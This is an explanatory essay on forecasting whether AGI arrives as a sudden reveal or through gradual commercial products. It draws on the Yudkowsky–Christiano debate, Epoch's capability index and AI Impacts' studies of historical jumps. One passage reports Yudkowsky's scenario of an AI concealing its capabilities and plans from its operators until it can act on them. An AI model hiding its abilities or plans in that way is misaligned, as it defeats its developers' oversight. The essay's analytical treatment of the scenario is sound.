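# Will AGI arrive as a sudden reveal or through visible commercial steps? How to forecast it

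## What a sudden or a gradual arrival would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work a skilled person can do at a computer, from writing software to closing a company's books. Forecasters disagree about when such a system will exist and whether the public will see it coming. Two imagined histories show why the second question matters.

In a gradual arrival, AGI is preceded by a series of commercial products, each only somewhat more capable than the one before. For example, a company might start by selling an assistant that drafts computer code. The next version finishes a day's programming without help, and a later one takes over the bookkeeping and customer letters. Eventually an office manager notices that the current version can do almost all computer work, though nobody can name the day this became true.

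In a sudden reveal, the public first learns of AGI from a system far ahead of anything previously available. For example, the assistant on sale might still lose track of any task longer than an afternoon when a laboratory holds a press conference to show a system that does the whole job. The laboratory's staff would have worked with the system for months, while the best product available to outsiders would be years of progress behind it.

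Commercial precursors are systems on sale that do part of what AGI would do, and outsiders can observe them through their use, revenue or effects on work. In a gradual arrival, a long series of precursors would come before AGI, and the last of them would be close to it in capability. Before a sudden reveal, even the most capable system on sale would be well short of AGI.

### Whether there is a single moment of arrival

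In September 2026 OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) recounts that Brockman had also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that no contract depended on the word any longer. An earlier agreement with Microsoft had included terms that AGI would trigger, so one of the few mechanisms that might have forced a company to put a date on AGI is gone.

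Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said within days that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. A month later Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, predicted AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide). He has listed continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning among the unsolved problems. Much of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the meaning has shifted since only technical papers used the term.

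How precisely AGI's arrival can be dated depends on how AGI is defined. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), a Chinese essay on what would count as AGI, compares several definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter asks for a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Confirming that a system had passed that threshold would require a survey of work across the economy, which would come after the fact. Google DeepMind grades systems on five levels by performance and breadth, which yields several dates. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to blend into growth already under way, so that people looking back would be unable to find a point where the growth changed.

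A system as uneven as Astra can meet one definition of AGI years before it meets another. 吴 reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office procedures, and 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks. If the last two tests are fair samples of computer work, Astra falls short of doing "nearly all" of it.

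The choice of definition also changes how likely a sudden or a gradual arrival is. Anyone who agrees with Brockman that AGI is here has to call its arrival gradual, since Astra was released as a product after a long line of others. A sudden reveal remains possible only under a stricter definition that no public system yet meets. A forecast of either outcome therefore means little unless the forecaster defines AGI.

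### Jumps, withheld models and slow uptake

People who expect AGI to come out of nowhere may have quite different mechanisms in mind, and each can occur without the others.

A capability jump is a single advance that raises a measure of capability well above its past trend. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It scored clearly above the trend of earlier models. Customers could use it from its release, so this jump was public.

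A laboratory can also withhold a model that is no jump in capability. Google published a description of its language model PaLM in April 2022, so the model was not secret, but did not offer it to outsiders. The data behind *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, list PaLM as unreleased and score it slightly below GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released three weeks earlier. Both scores have wide error bars, but nothing suggests that Google was hiding a jump.

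AI companies are again debating whether to withhold models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, used more than two dozen sources to report on models that the two companies have not released. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, the internal debate includes whether to keep future frontier models inside the company permanently. The same report mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which a mathematician at Anthropic presented with the help of a Claude model that the company had not released. The accounts of the debate come from unnamed insiders. Whether or not the proof holds up, its presentation shows that a company can reveal a model's results before releasing the model.

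Slow uptake can hide a gradual arrival from anyone who watches only revenue or employment figures. It can't produce a sudden reveal as defined here, because the strong system was available all along to anyone who wanted to try it. Electric motors were on sale in the 1880s, but most American factories still ran on steam and water in 1900. The motors were neither secret nor unexpectedly good; owners took decades to rebuild their factories around them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow the same slow and uncertain path into use. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens quotes this prediction to dispute their wider view.

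### A jump to AGI and an explosion after it

People also confuse the sudden arrival of AGI with rapid progress after it arrives. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, distinguishes the two hypotheses. "Sudden emergence" is a leap from mostly inconsequential systems to AGI, and an "explosive aftermath" is a burst of progress that begins after AGI has arrived. Issa Rice's wiki entry *Sudden emergence* describes the first as a discontinuity to AGI, as opposed to one from it, and adds that people who say "hard takeoff" often leave unclear which they mean.

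Either a sudden or a gradual arrival could be followed by ordinary or explosive progress. A laboratory could reveal AGI without warning and then spend a decade improving it at an ordinary rate. Or products could lead step by step to AGI, giving the public ample warning of its arrival, after which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes explosive.

The best-known argument for explosive progress is that an AI as good as its designers could design a better one, which could design a better one still. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* accepts this as a reason to expect very fast progress once systems reach human level, but points out that it leaves open how the rate of progress changes before then. AI may speed up research somewhat long before it can replace researchers. The case for a sudden jump needs a further claim, that self-improvement hardly works below some threshold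 and works very well above it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended a threshold of this kind, while Paul Christiano expects very powerful AI to come some years before incredibly powerful AI.

The same essay distinguishes "fast" from "discontinuous". World output over ten thousand years fits a single accelerating curve, yet on a scale of millennia the industrial revolution seems sudden. Whether a change looks sudden depends on the time scale, so forecasters need to agree on one.

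### Measuring distance in months of trend

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technological progress, measures the size of a jump in years of past progress. A ten-year discontinuity is an advance that achieves at once what would have taken ten years on the old trend. AI progresses fast enough that months are a better unit.

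The measure of capability used here is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes it as a composite of nearly 40 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Epoch AI uses results from models that took several benchmarks to estimate how hard each one is, and gives every model a single score. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful, according to Globaia, a site that charts the index.

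Epoch AI estimated the speed of the public frontier by fitting two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the record rose by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after it (90% interval 13 to 18). The date of the break is much less certain than the change in speed, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve. Its later analysis, using data as of 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. About 15 points a year is a reasonable round figure for the whole period since April 2024.

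A month of trend is the progress the public frontier normally makes in a month, or 1.25 points at this rate. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 125.8, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0. That 24-point gap equals about 19 months of trend, but it took 29 months because progress was slower during the first part of that period. Revealing a system 19 months of trend ahead of the public frontier would therefore be like showing GPT-5 to people who had never used anything better than GPT-4.

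Ordinary releases raise the record by much less than that. The four record-setting models that OpenAI released between December 2025 and April 2026 each raised it by one to three points, or roughly one to two and a half months of progress at the trend rate. Even the o1-mini jump described above put the model only about 4 points above the trend line for older models. That equals three months of progress at the current rate, or eight months at the older models' rate of 6 points a year, and the score was within Epoch AI's 90% prediction band for those models.

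Small gaps between a new record and the trend will be hard to tell from noise. The later trend line reaches 168.8 when extended to 3 December 2026, with a 90% band for the next record of roughly 165 to 175. A new model could be five months ahead of the trend and still fall within that band.

Epoch AI refits the index as it adds models and benchmarks, so old scores change slightly (GPT-4's is 126.2 in the September data). Epoch AI calls the underlying method an early attempt, and Google DeepMind, whose models are among those ranked, funded the work and contributed researchers to it. A more serious limitation for forecasting AGI is that no score on the index marks its arrival. The index can measure how far apart two systems are, but not how far either is from doing nearly all computer work. Astra's weak results on office procedures are a reason not to infer the second from the first.

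### The gap formula

With distances in months, the ways in which a revealed system could come to be far ahead fit on one line:

**gap at reveal = capability jump + release lag × internal pace**

The formula is this reference's own bookkeeping. It comes from no published model, and nobody has fitted it to data.

The gap at reveal is how far the new system is ahead of the best earlier public one, measured in months of progress at the public trend rate. The capability jump, in the same unit, is how much a single advance adds beyond steady progress. The release lag is the number of calendar months between when a developer's own staff first use a model and when outsiders can use it. The internal pace is how fast capability grows inside the laboratory, as a multiple of the public trend rate. At a pace of one, a month of internal work produces a month of progress at the public rate. One would expect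 a higher pace if AI had begun to speed up AI research, with each better model helping to produce the next.

A laboratory sells today roughly what its staff began using one release lag ago. The staff have kept working since then, so their lead over the public product is the lag multiplied by their pace of progress. A long lag at an ordinary pace can therefore produce the same lead as a short lag at a fast pace.

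The formula overstates the gap if rival companies keep releasing strong models, because the best public system moves closer to the laboratory's. If the laboratory announces its system before selling it, the public learns of the gap sooner, when it is smaller. A forecaster who counts a breakthrough as a jump and also includes it in the internal pace counts it twice.

The formula also shows what someone has to believe to expect AGI soon with few visible signs. Suppose the best product today is D months of trend short of AGI, and AGI arrives t months from now. If the public frontier keeps to its trend, products will cover t of those months, and the remaining D − t must appear all at once as the gap at reveal. Nobody knows D, and it depends on the definition of AGI. But anyone who thinks today's products are far from AGI and still expects it soon must expect a large gap. With a small jump, a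 short lag and a pace near one, the right-hand side of the formula is only a few months, and the public would have a nearly general product shortly before AGI. For the gap to be large, the jump, the lag or the pace must be large, or the lag and pace must both be well above normal. Someone who thinks D is already small can expect AGI soon without any of these conditions, and is predicting a gradual arrival.

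An estimate starts with the definition of AGI, because that fixes D. The capability jump comes next, since other technologies and past AI models provide a public record of how often large jumps occur. Internal pace is harder to check because the evidence comes largely from what laboratories disclose about their own research. The release lag is best estimated after that, because it depends on company policy, which can change within a week, so the newest evidence matters most. Revenue, adoption and market prices help show how close current products are to AGI. Forecasters can use them to check whether the distance left for a reveal is as large as they assumed, but not as inputs to the calculation itself.

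## Arguments that weaker products will come first, and the replies

A large capability jump is the most direct way for a laboratory to get far ahead of everything on sale. People argued about whether AI is prone to such jumps long before there were many AI products. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Hanson expected AI to change the world over decades, as industrialisation did. Yudkowsky thought machines could go from roughly human to far beyond human in anything from a few hours to a few years. Scott Alexander, who recounts the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), writes that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has since taken up the gradualist side. In "Takeoff speeds" (2018), Christiano argued that weaker but very useful systems will come first.

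In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in a chat channel, then argued with Christiano. MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November. They often talk past each other, but the exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) still makes it fairly clear which steps of the argument they disagree about.

### Why a slightly worse system should come earlier

Christiano expects people to see AGI coming and invest heavily in it, so many teams will be competing to build it. Before any of them can build an extremely capable system, one of them can probably build a slightly worse one that would still be enormously useful, with almost as large an effect on economic growth. Somebody will therefore build and use the weaker system first.

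He also applies this argument to investment. Suppose a company can raise some sum to train an AGI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could almost certainly have justified raising half as much for a system that would only transform the world, and would have made enormous profits in those six months. The same reasoning applies to the system before that one, and so on back through a chain of ever weaker systems, with no long gap in which a rival could have made a fortune but didn't.

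Christiano reasons the same way about generality, the ability to take on any task. If generality is very valuable, designers will accept a slow or expensive system to get it, so the first general systems should be weak.

The argument that weaker products will come first depends largely on competition. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that broke the trend in computer Go. Christiano answered that such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers had set the records. In an industry that has already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on research, the easy improvements are gone and it is hard to pull ahead. He accepted that a single project may suddenly start working once its developers learn a missing trick, but he doesn't expect this of the best systems in the field.

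Christiano, the leading gradualist, allowed for exceptions. If research spending went from $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in one year, his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's. If people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then changed their minds, he would expect an abrupt takeoff, meaning a rapid rise from modest AI to AI that transforms the world. Alexander reports that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, so anyone who cites "Takeoff speeds" to dismiss a sudden arrival is more confident than Christiano was.

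### The output test

Christiano made his prediction testable by stating that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

Alexander estimates that world output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of roughly 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. If the growth rate roughly doubled every year, it would go from 3% to 6%, 12%, 25%, 50% and then 100%. In the four years before the 100% year, output would multiply by 1.06 × 1.12 × 1.25 × 1.50, or about 2.2. That is more than a doubling, so Christiano would win, even though the economy had taken only five years to go from ordinary growth to doubling in a single year.

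So the usual name for his view, "slow takeoff", is misleading. Alexander makes this point in a later essay, *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, where he writes that the face of Mount Everest is continuous but you still wouldn't want to ski down it. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

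Yudkowsky expects Christiano's prediction to fail. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, growth stays near 5% a year until an AI kills everyone, with no four-year doubling beforehand. The two therefore disagree about something observable, but events would settle the question only at the end. Christiano said Yudkowsky couldn't win a similar bet on growth "until doom".

The test is only a partial guide to how AGI will arrive. If output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, AI short of the most powerful kind has presumably had huge economic effects, but a laboratory could still reveal a system two years ahead of the products behind that growth. AGI could also arrive through a long series of releases that everybody followed, while firms took years to reorganise around them. Growth might then stay low and later rise so steeply that the one-year doubling came first, and Christiano would lose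 the bet even though no company had hidden anything.

### Thresholds, and the step from apes to humans

Yudkowsky agrees that a slightly worse system nearly always exists earlier, but disputes that it is nearly as useful. In his view, Christiano assumes that a precursor with 95% of the technology also had a large share of the effect, which is often untrue. For example, no earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, and no cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin and carried a tenth as many transactions.

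Yudkowsky's clearest case is a nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons produces the next and the reactor's design fixes the factor by which their number changes. With a factor of 0.999, a burst of neutrons shrinks to about 0.00005 of its original size after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 0.2% higher, at 1.001, the burst grows about 22,000-fold over the same period. Yudkowsky says that an almost critical reactor did exist about an hour before the first critical one.

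The example shows that smooth progress in a design can abruptly change what it does, but not that intelligence has such a threshold. Physicists could also calculate the factor and knew that its critical value was 1, whereas nobody has an equivalent number for AI. Without such a number, there is less reason to believe in a threshold, but people are also less likely to notice if one is close.

Yudkowsky's main evidence that intelligence has a threshold is the step from other apes to humans. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery, yet they have made no partial progress toward reaching the Moon. Evolution added relatively few genes to an ape adapted to ape problems, and the result could eventually do metallurgy and nuclear physics. He concludes that there must be a small design change that unlocks many abilities at once. Alexander adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled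 from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but only the second step led to spaceships.

Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for scientific ability, and that a trait can change very quickly when nothing has been selecting for it. Alexander compares this to a company that keeps improving its products but forgets to set up a sales department. When the chief executive starts one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so they should find such improvements early, while the improvements are still small.

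Yudkowsky argued that this explains why evolution took so long to find the step, but doesn't show that there is no step. If a small change can turn a narrow mind into a general one, developers can stumble on it too, whatever they are optimising for. He granted that the first general AI will probably be simpler than a chimpanzee's brain. But a laboratory that sees an exciting result can give the system a hundred times more computing power, and he saw no reason to expect years of profitable products between that result and the scaled-up system.

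Alexander was persuaded that the ape comparison deserves little weight, and its details support him. The transition from apes to humans had intermediate stages, such as *Homo erectus*, which probably had language but no mathematics and spread over most of the Old World. The transition took about seven million of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year, though Alexander himself calls this comparison forced. A year would be very fast by Christiano's standard, but companies now release several record-setting models a year. Even a transition as abrupt as the human one could therefore produce a series of commercial products, if developers kept releasing the systems they had.

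Yudkowsky's position is also hard to test against later events. In 2021 he described OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as general in a "weirdly shallow" way. He said he would be only mildly surprised if AI were a big deal ten years later without being AGI, and that he could imagine much better coding assistants by then. Strong commercial systems in 2026 therefore don't refute him. They do fit Christiano's prediction of gradually rising value in many industries, and a forecaster should give Christiano some credit for that.

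### Precursors that never earn much

Yudkowsky also argues, without assuming a threshold in intelligence, that weaker systems may work well but never become important products because something stops people from using them. He suggests that the company whose AI ends the world could use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators approved it. Similarly, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour changes little, because people can already design one in a day, and trials and approval take years. He thinks the modern economy doesn't reward small amounts of cleverness, only inventions powerful enough to get around the rules.

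Unreliability can have the same effect. Yudkowsky expects AGI to come from a research project with a prototype, and he thinks prototypes are well ahead of anything a company can sell. Researchers can show what is possible with a system that is still too unreliable for customers, who need it to work every day and handle the many exceptions in office work.

He also describes a case in which the AI hides what it can do. A system that could conceal 95% of its plans from its operators would have good reason to behave well, because it would probably get caught if it didn't. A slightly better system that could conceal all of its plans might act on them at once. The earlier system would look harmless or weak to outsiders, and even to its developer.

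Christiano found it improbable that every country would block every use. Factories, solar panels, semiconductors, mining equipment and everything that goes into a data centre could all be improved. He argued that if a prototype could come from nowhere and transform the world, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes come from nowhere too, and he asked Yudkowsky for precedents. Yudkowsky offered AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which had shocked specialists. Christiano guessed that its economic value was small, though he said he didn't know what it was good for.

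The regulatory argument is much stronger for cars and medicines than for software, because customers can try a new program without waiting for regulators to approve it, as they must with a vaccine. Yudkowsky conceded this when the two tried to agree on a bet. He said that if he had to pick something whose revenue would jump, he would look to a lightly regulated product such as Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. Unreliability is a better reason to expect weak sales, since an assistant that makes one serious error a week may impress a researcher but be worthless to an accountant.

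### Four reasons to expect a jump at AGI

AI Impacts collected and answered a wider set of arguments that AGI in particular will involve a jump. It found none convincing enough to raise the probability of a jump above the very low rate it assumes for technology in general, though it calls the question open.

One argument is that intelligence may rest on a single simple algorithm, so researchers might find it in one step and make enormous progress. Evolution reached human intelligence relatively quickly, which is some reason to suspect the algorithm is simple. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. To be persuaded, it would need evidence both that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

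A forecaster who expects a jump from a new algorithm must also believe that current methods lack something important. Some people think deep learning, the method behind today's models, needs only more computing power and adjustment to produce AGI. If they are right, the main discovery has already been made in public, and the remaining work is scaling, which usually gives steady progress.

Another argument for a sudden reveal is that software is cheap to copy. Developing the first AGI may cost a fortune, but a second copy costs almost nothing, so the world could go from one to millions very quickly. AI Impacts compares this with a new audio player. Its developer can put it on every computer in the world, but each copy replaces a slightly worse player that was already there. Copying a finished system multiplies the effect of a jump that has already happened, and it's hard to see how it could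 create one. If a laboratory did reveal AGI far ahead of its competitors, cheap copies would make the following months more chaotic, but they aren't a reason to expect such a reveal.

Steady progress can also cause a sudden jump in value when it crosses a payoff threshold. A boat that improves a little every year may one day reach the next island, making boats much more valuable without any leap in boat-building. AI Impacts answers with an invented example about guns. Suppose guns now fire at 100 metres per second, and one firing at just over 500 is a hundred times more useful than one firing at just under 500, but extra speed otherwise helps only slightly. Manufacturers know what the faster gun would be worth, so they will pay for it as soon as it costs a little less than a hundred times as much to make.

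For example, if the old gun costs 1 and is worth 1, and the first fast gun costs 95 and is worth 100, the buyer's value per unit spent rises from 1 to about 1.05, a gain of 5%. People have put so much effort into reaching the threshold that the cost absorbs nearly all of the benefit. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how well this theory holds in practice, but thinks nuclear weapons fit it. They were a leap in explosive power per kilogram, but not obviously in destruction per dollar.

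The example helps the gradualist less than it first appears to, because the gun's speed still jumps from 100 to 500, as AI Impacts acknowledges. AI Impacts claims that *value for money* stays smooth, whereas the gap at reveal measures capability. A laboratory could spend a vast sum on a system that was far more capable than any product but no better value for money, and the public would still be astonished. The theory does predict heavy spending beforehand, which outsiders might be able to see.

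The last of the four arguments is that human ability is a threshold. An AI slightly worse than a person might be worth little, while one slightly better could take that person's job. Because human labour is used everywhere, passing that threshold would matter more than almost any other technical advance. AI Impacts replies that people differ widely in skill, and that an AI overtakes them at different times on different tasks. GPT-6 Astra's uneven results fit this reply.

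In some jobs, an AI assistant's value may rise steeply when it masters the last step. A company whose assistant handles nineteen of the twenty steps in closing its books still needs a bookkeeper. But customers could already have bought the nineteen-step version, and the company's wage bill would change abruptly after a release that was only a small advance on the one before.

### When effort does not smooth the way

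The gun example works because of the unstated assumptions that the manufacturers know where the threshold is, that more than one of them can reach it, and that they make money only by selling guns.

Without that foresight, value for money can jump. Suppose a manufacturer stumbles on a design that fires at 500 metres per second and costs 5 to make. The buyer now gets 20 units of value per unit spent, up from 1 with the old gun, because nobody had foreseen the value of that speed and worked harder to reach it earlier. AI developers know that AGI would be valuable and say openly that they want to build it, but they don't know which particular ability would make a system general, the equivalent of 500 metres per second for the gun. If there is no such ability, foresight hardly matters, because there is nothing to miss. If Yudkowsky is right that there is one, developers may well recognise it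 only afterwards.

A manufacturer with competitors has to build the fast gun as soon as it is barely worth building, or someone else will, while a manufacturer without competitors can wait until costs have fallen and keep most of the gain. Yudkowsky thinks DeepMind had this kind of advantage with AlphaFold 2, since it alone knew how to combine so many techniques in one system. Christiano expects such leads to shrink as investment grows. But in the same conversation he admitted that he had wrongly predicted Google would compete harder with Nvidia in the market for AI chips. Even a rich company with its own chips may not pursue an obvious opportunity when, in theory, it should.

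A reason to sell is the condition that bears most directly on a sudden reveal. A gun maker earns nothing from a gun it doesn't sell, but an AI developer can benefit from a model it doesn't sell by using it for research or to run the business. Christiano's reasoning doesn't depend on sales. He argued that someone with a weaker system could use it to gain a military advantage, which requires no customers, and he expected companies to reinvest much of what their AI produced. If he is right, people will use weaker systems before AGI arrives, but companies will decide whether outsiders can buy them.

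Competition may push a company either to release a system or to hold it back. A laboratory that holds back loses customers to a rival's product, but a release shows rivals what is possible and lets them study the system. The gun example has no such drawback, because the best thing its manufacturers can do with a fast gun is sell it.

### How much could change before AGI

*Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, written by the research organisation Forethought about three years after the launch of ChatGPT, compares three possible paths. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly produces extremely advanced systems. In a "turbocharged economy", AI that can carry out longer and longer tasks drives growth across many sectors, and people learn by trial and error to manage it well before any intelligence explosion. On the "epistemics first"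 path, AI becomes part of how people find information and make decisions, and its role goes largely unnoticed.

Forethought doubts that AI will leave the world much as it is until AGI arrives. It thinks today's systems are close to ones that could power important changes, and points out that technologies rarely advance in large jumps. It also expects people to adopt new systems faster than sceptics think. About a billion people were already using chatbots every week, and developers can add AI to platforms that people already have, as they did with spam filters in email. Some uses need few direct users. For example, if journalists consulted automated forecasts, their readers would benefit without using the software themselves.

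The billion users are good evidence against the strong version of Yudkowsky's claim that barriers will keep precursors from mattering, since regulation did not keep chatbots from a mass audience. The figure is weaker evidence about economic value, because someone who asks for a recipe once a week counts as a user. The remark about rare jumps adds little to the AI Impacts verdict, since both rest on the general record of technology. Forethought's conclusion is tentative. It gives no probability for any path and says it is not clearly wrong to focus on the silent one.

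More importantly, large changes before AGI would not rule out a sudden reveal. Forethought's turbocharged economy scenario also ends in an intelligence explosion, only later. By then the public would be used to AI agents, new fortunes and mass redundancies, but its knowledge of the best system inside a laboratory could still be a year or two out of date. The case that AI will change the world before AGI arrives is considerably stronger than the case that the last step will be visible.

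### Smooth capability, uneven public record

Even if Christiano is entirely right that capability grows without a single jump, outsiders may still see uneven progress. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and everything changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200. The rate of progress is the same in both years, but people notice results and can't directly see the underlying capability.

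Income also gives a distorted picture. Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to bet on whether Codex's income would rise smoothly, but never settled on terms. Christiano thought programmers might adopt it slowly, which would make income look smooth even if the model improved in leaps. Yudkowsky worried that competition would hold income well below the value customers received.

Release decisions are the greatest source of unevenness. Christiano expected usefulness to rise smoothly, "with step sizes determined by arbitrary decisions about when to release something". If a laboratory improves its models at exactly the public trend rate and releases one every two months, customers see steps of two months of trend. If neither it nor its rivals release anything for 18 months, its next model is 18 months of trend ahead of the last public one, nearly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, even though the laboratory's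 own staff saw steady improvement throughout.

Christiano's argument is therefore a reason to expect a small capability jump in the gap formula. It is a much weaker reason to expect a short release lag, because it implies that someone will use each weaker system but not who that will be.

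## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trend

Yudkowsky and Christiano traded historical examples, but examples picked to support an argument can't show how common jumps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) is a better guide. It looked for jumps in 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

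### Measuring a jump in years

For each technology, the researchers chose a measure, such as the speed of a message across the Atlantic, and collected its records over time. They estimated the past trend in those records, usually as a straight line or an exponential. Then they calculated how many years of progress on that trend each new record represented, and subtracted the years that had actually passed since the previous record.

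AI Impacts illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new development takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* subtracts the time elapsed since the last advance, so a century's worth of expected progress that comes at once after a hundred years without improvement counts as a jump of zero. By the same rule, a model that delivers 18 months' worth of expected progress after 18 months without a release is not a jump. The investigation is therefore evidence about the capability jump in the gap formula, not the release lag.

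AI Impacts calls a jump of at least 100 years "large". Many historical records are noisy or patchy, so the next point can be decades off a best-guess trend line even if nothing remarkable happened. A researcher therefore also judged whether each jump clearly broke an established trend.

Of the 38 trends, 15 contained a large jump, and 12 (32%) contained one that was also clear. Ten events produced all the large, clear jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists them:

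- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first working transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second working transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic that superconducts at a much higher temperature than earlier materials

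Four of the ten jumps come from three closely related measures of how fast something can cross the Atlantic, so the list contains fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence. Some famous inventions are missing. The researchers found no sudden break from the trend in American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived, and they couldn't establish a clear one in book prices after the printing press.

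### Which measures jump

Several of the ten events achieved something that few people wanted. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles high, when the previous record was around one mile. The shells were small, though, and the gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

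AI Impacts distinguishes features, which are desirable but not the main point of a technology, from performance, which is roughly what the technology is for. It also distinguishes products from technical measures of basic physics.

| Type of measure | Example | Trends | Trends with a large jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | Size of the largest ship | 16 | 11 |
| Technical feature | Light intensity | 8 | 3 |
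| Product performance | Cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 0 |
| All other types | Total production of books | 8 | 1 |

These counts include large jumps that weren't clear, which is why they add up to 15 trends and not 12.

If AI follows this pattern, single abilities may jump while the usefulness of the whole product rises steadily. A new model might be far better than the last one at mathematics but only slightly better at closing a company's books. AGI, as defined here, depends on performance across nearly all computer work, so the table is some reason to expect commercial products that come close to AGI before it arrives.

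This isn't a strong reason, because if one performance trend in four had a large jump, a sample of six trends would still have no large jumps about 18% of the time. Grace also notes that features may be easier to measure than other things, which would make jumps in them easier to find.

Some of the jumps came from steady progress that the chosen measure left out. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, a speed that the best ocean liners didn't average until about 1909, but it couldn't fly far enough to cross an ocean. Planes became faster and flew further over the next 16 years, but their speed didn't count towards the Atlantic record until 1919, when they could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so. The first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, a jump that anyone who followed aviation could have predicted.

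Grace thinks an observer could have predicted the missile's jump in the same way. An unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any plane of the 1950s. Rockets were improving faster than planes, so the first rocket with enough range was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin.

The number of jobs an AI assistant can do alone might likewise stay near zero for years while its error rate falls, and then rise steeply. A forecaster who followed the error rate would be much less surprised, as long as outsiders could test the current version.

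### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful, which is two doublings, or one every 500 years. An early atomic bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. That is another eleven doublings, which would have taken roughly 5,500 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, which calculates the trend from the underlying data, estimates the jump at around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Other ways of fitting the trend give more than 3,000 years.

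Nothing suggests that nuclear weapons suddenly made explosive energy much cheaper. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920, and the same explosive power from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 with the cost of the Manhattan Project included. AI Impacts calls this evidence weak. The TNT price covers only the explosive material, not the rest of the bomb, and there is no long series of prices from which to measure a jump.

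Cost-effectiveness might have jumped if the measure had included delivery. *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015) points out that one plane can carry an atomic bomb, while delivering the same power in ordinary bombs takes many planes and crews, which cost much more than the bombs themselves. Nuclear weapons also became cheaper. Using an American plan from 2013, AI Impacts very roughly estimates $400 per ton of TNT equivalent, about one-fortieth of the early figure. A first system that is poor value for money may not stay that way for long.

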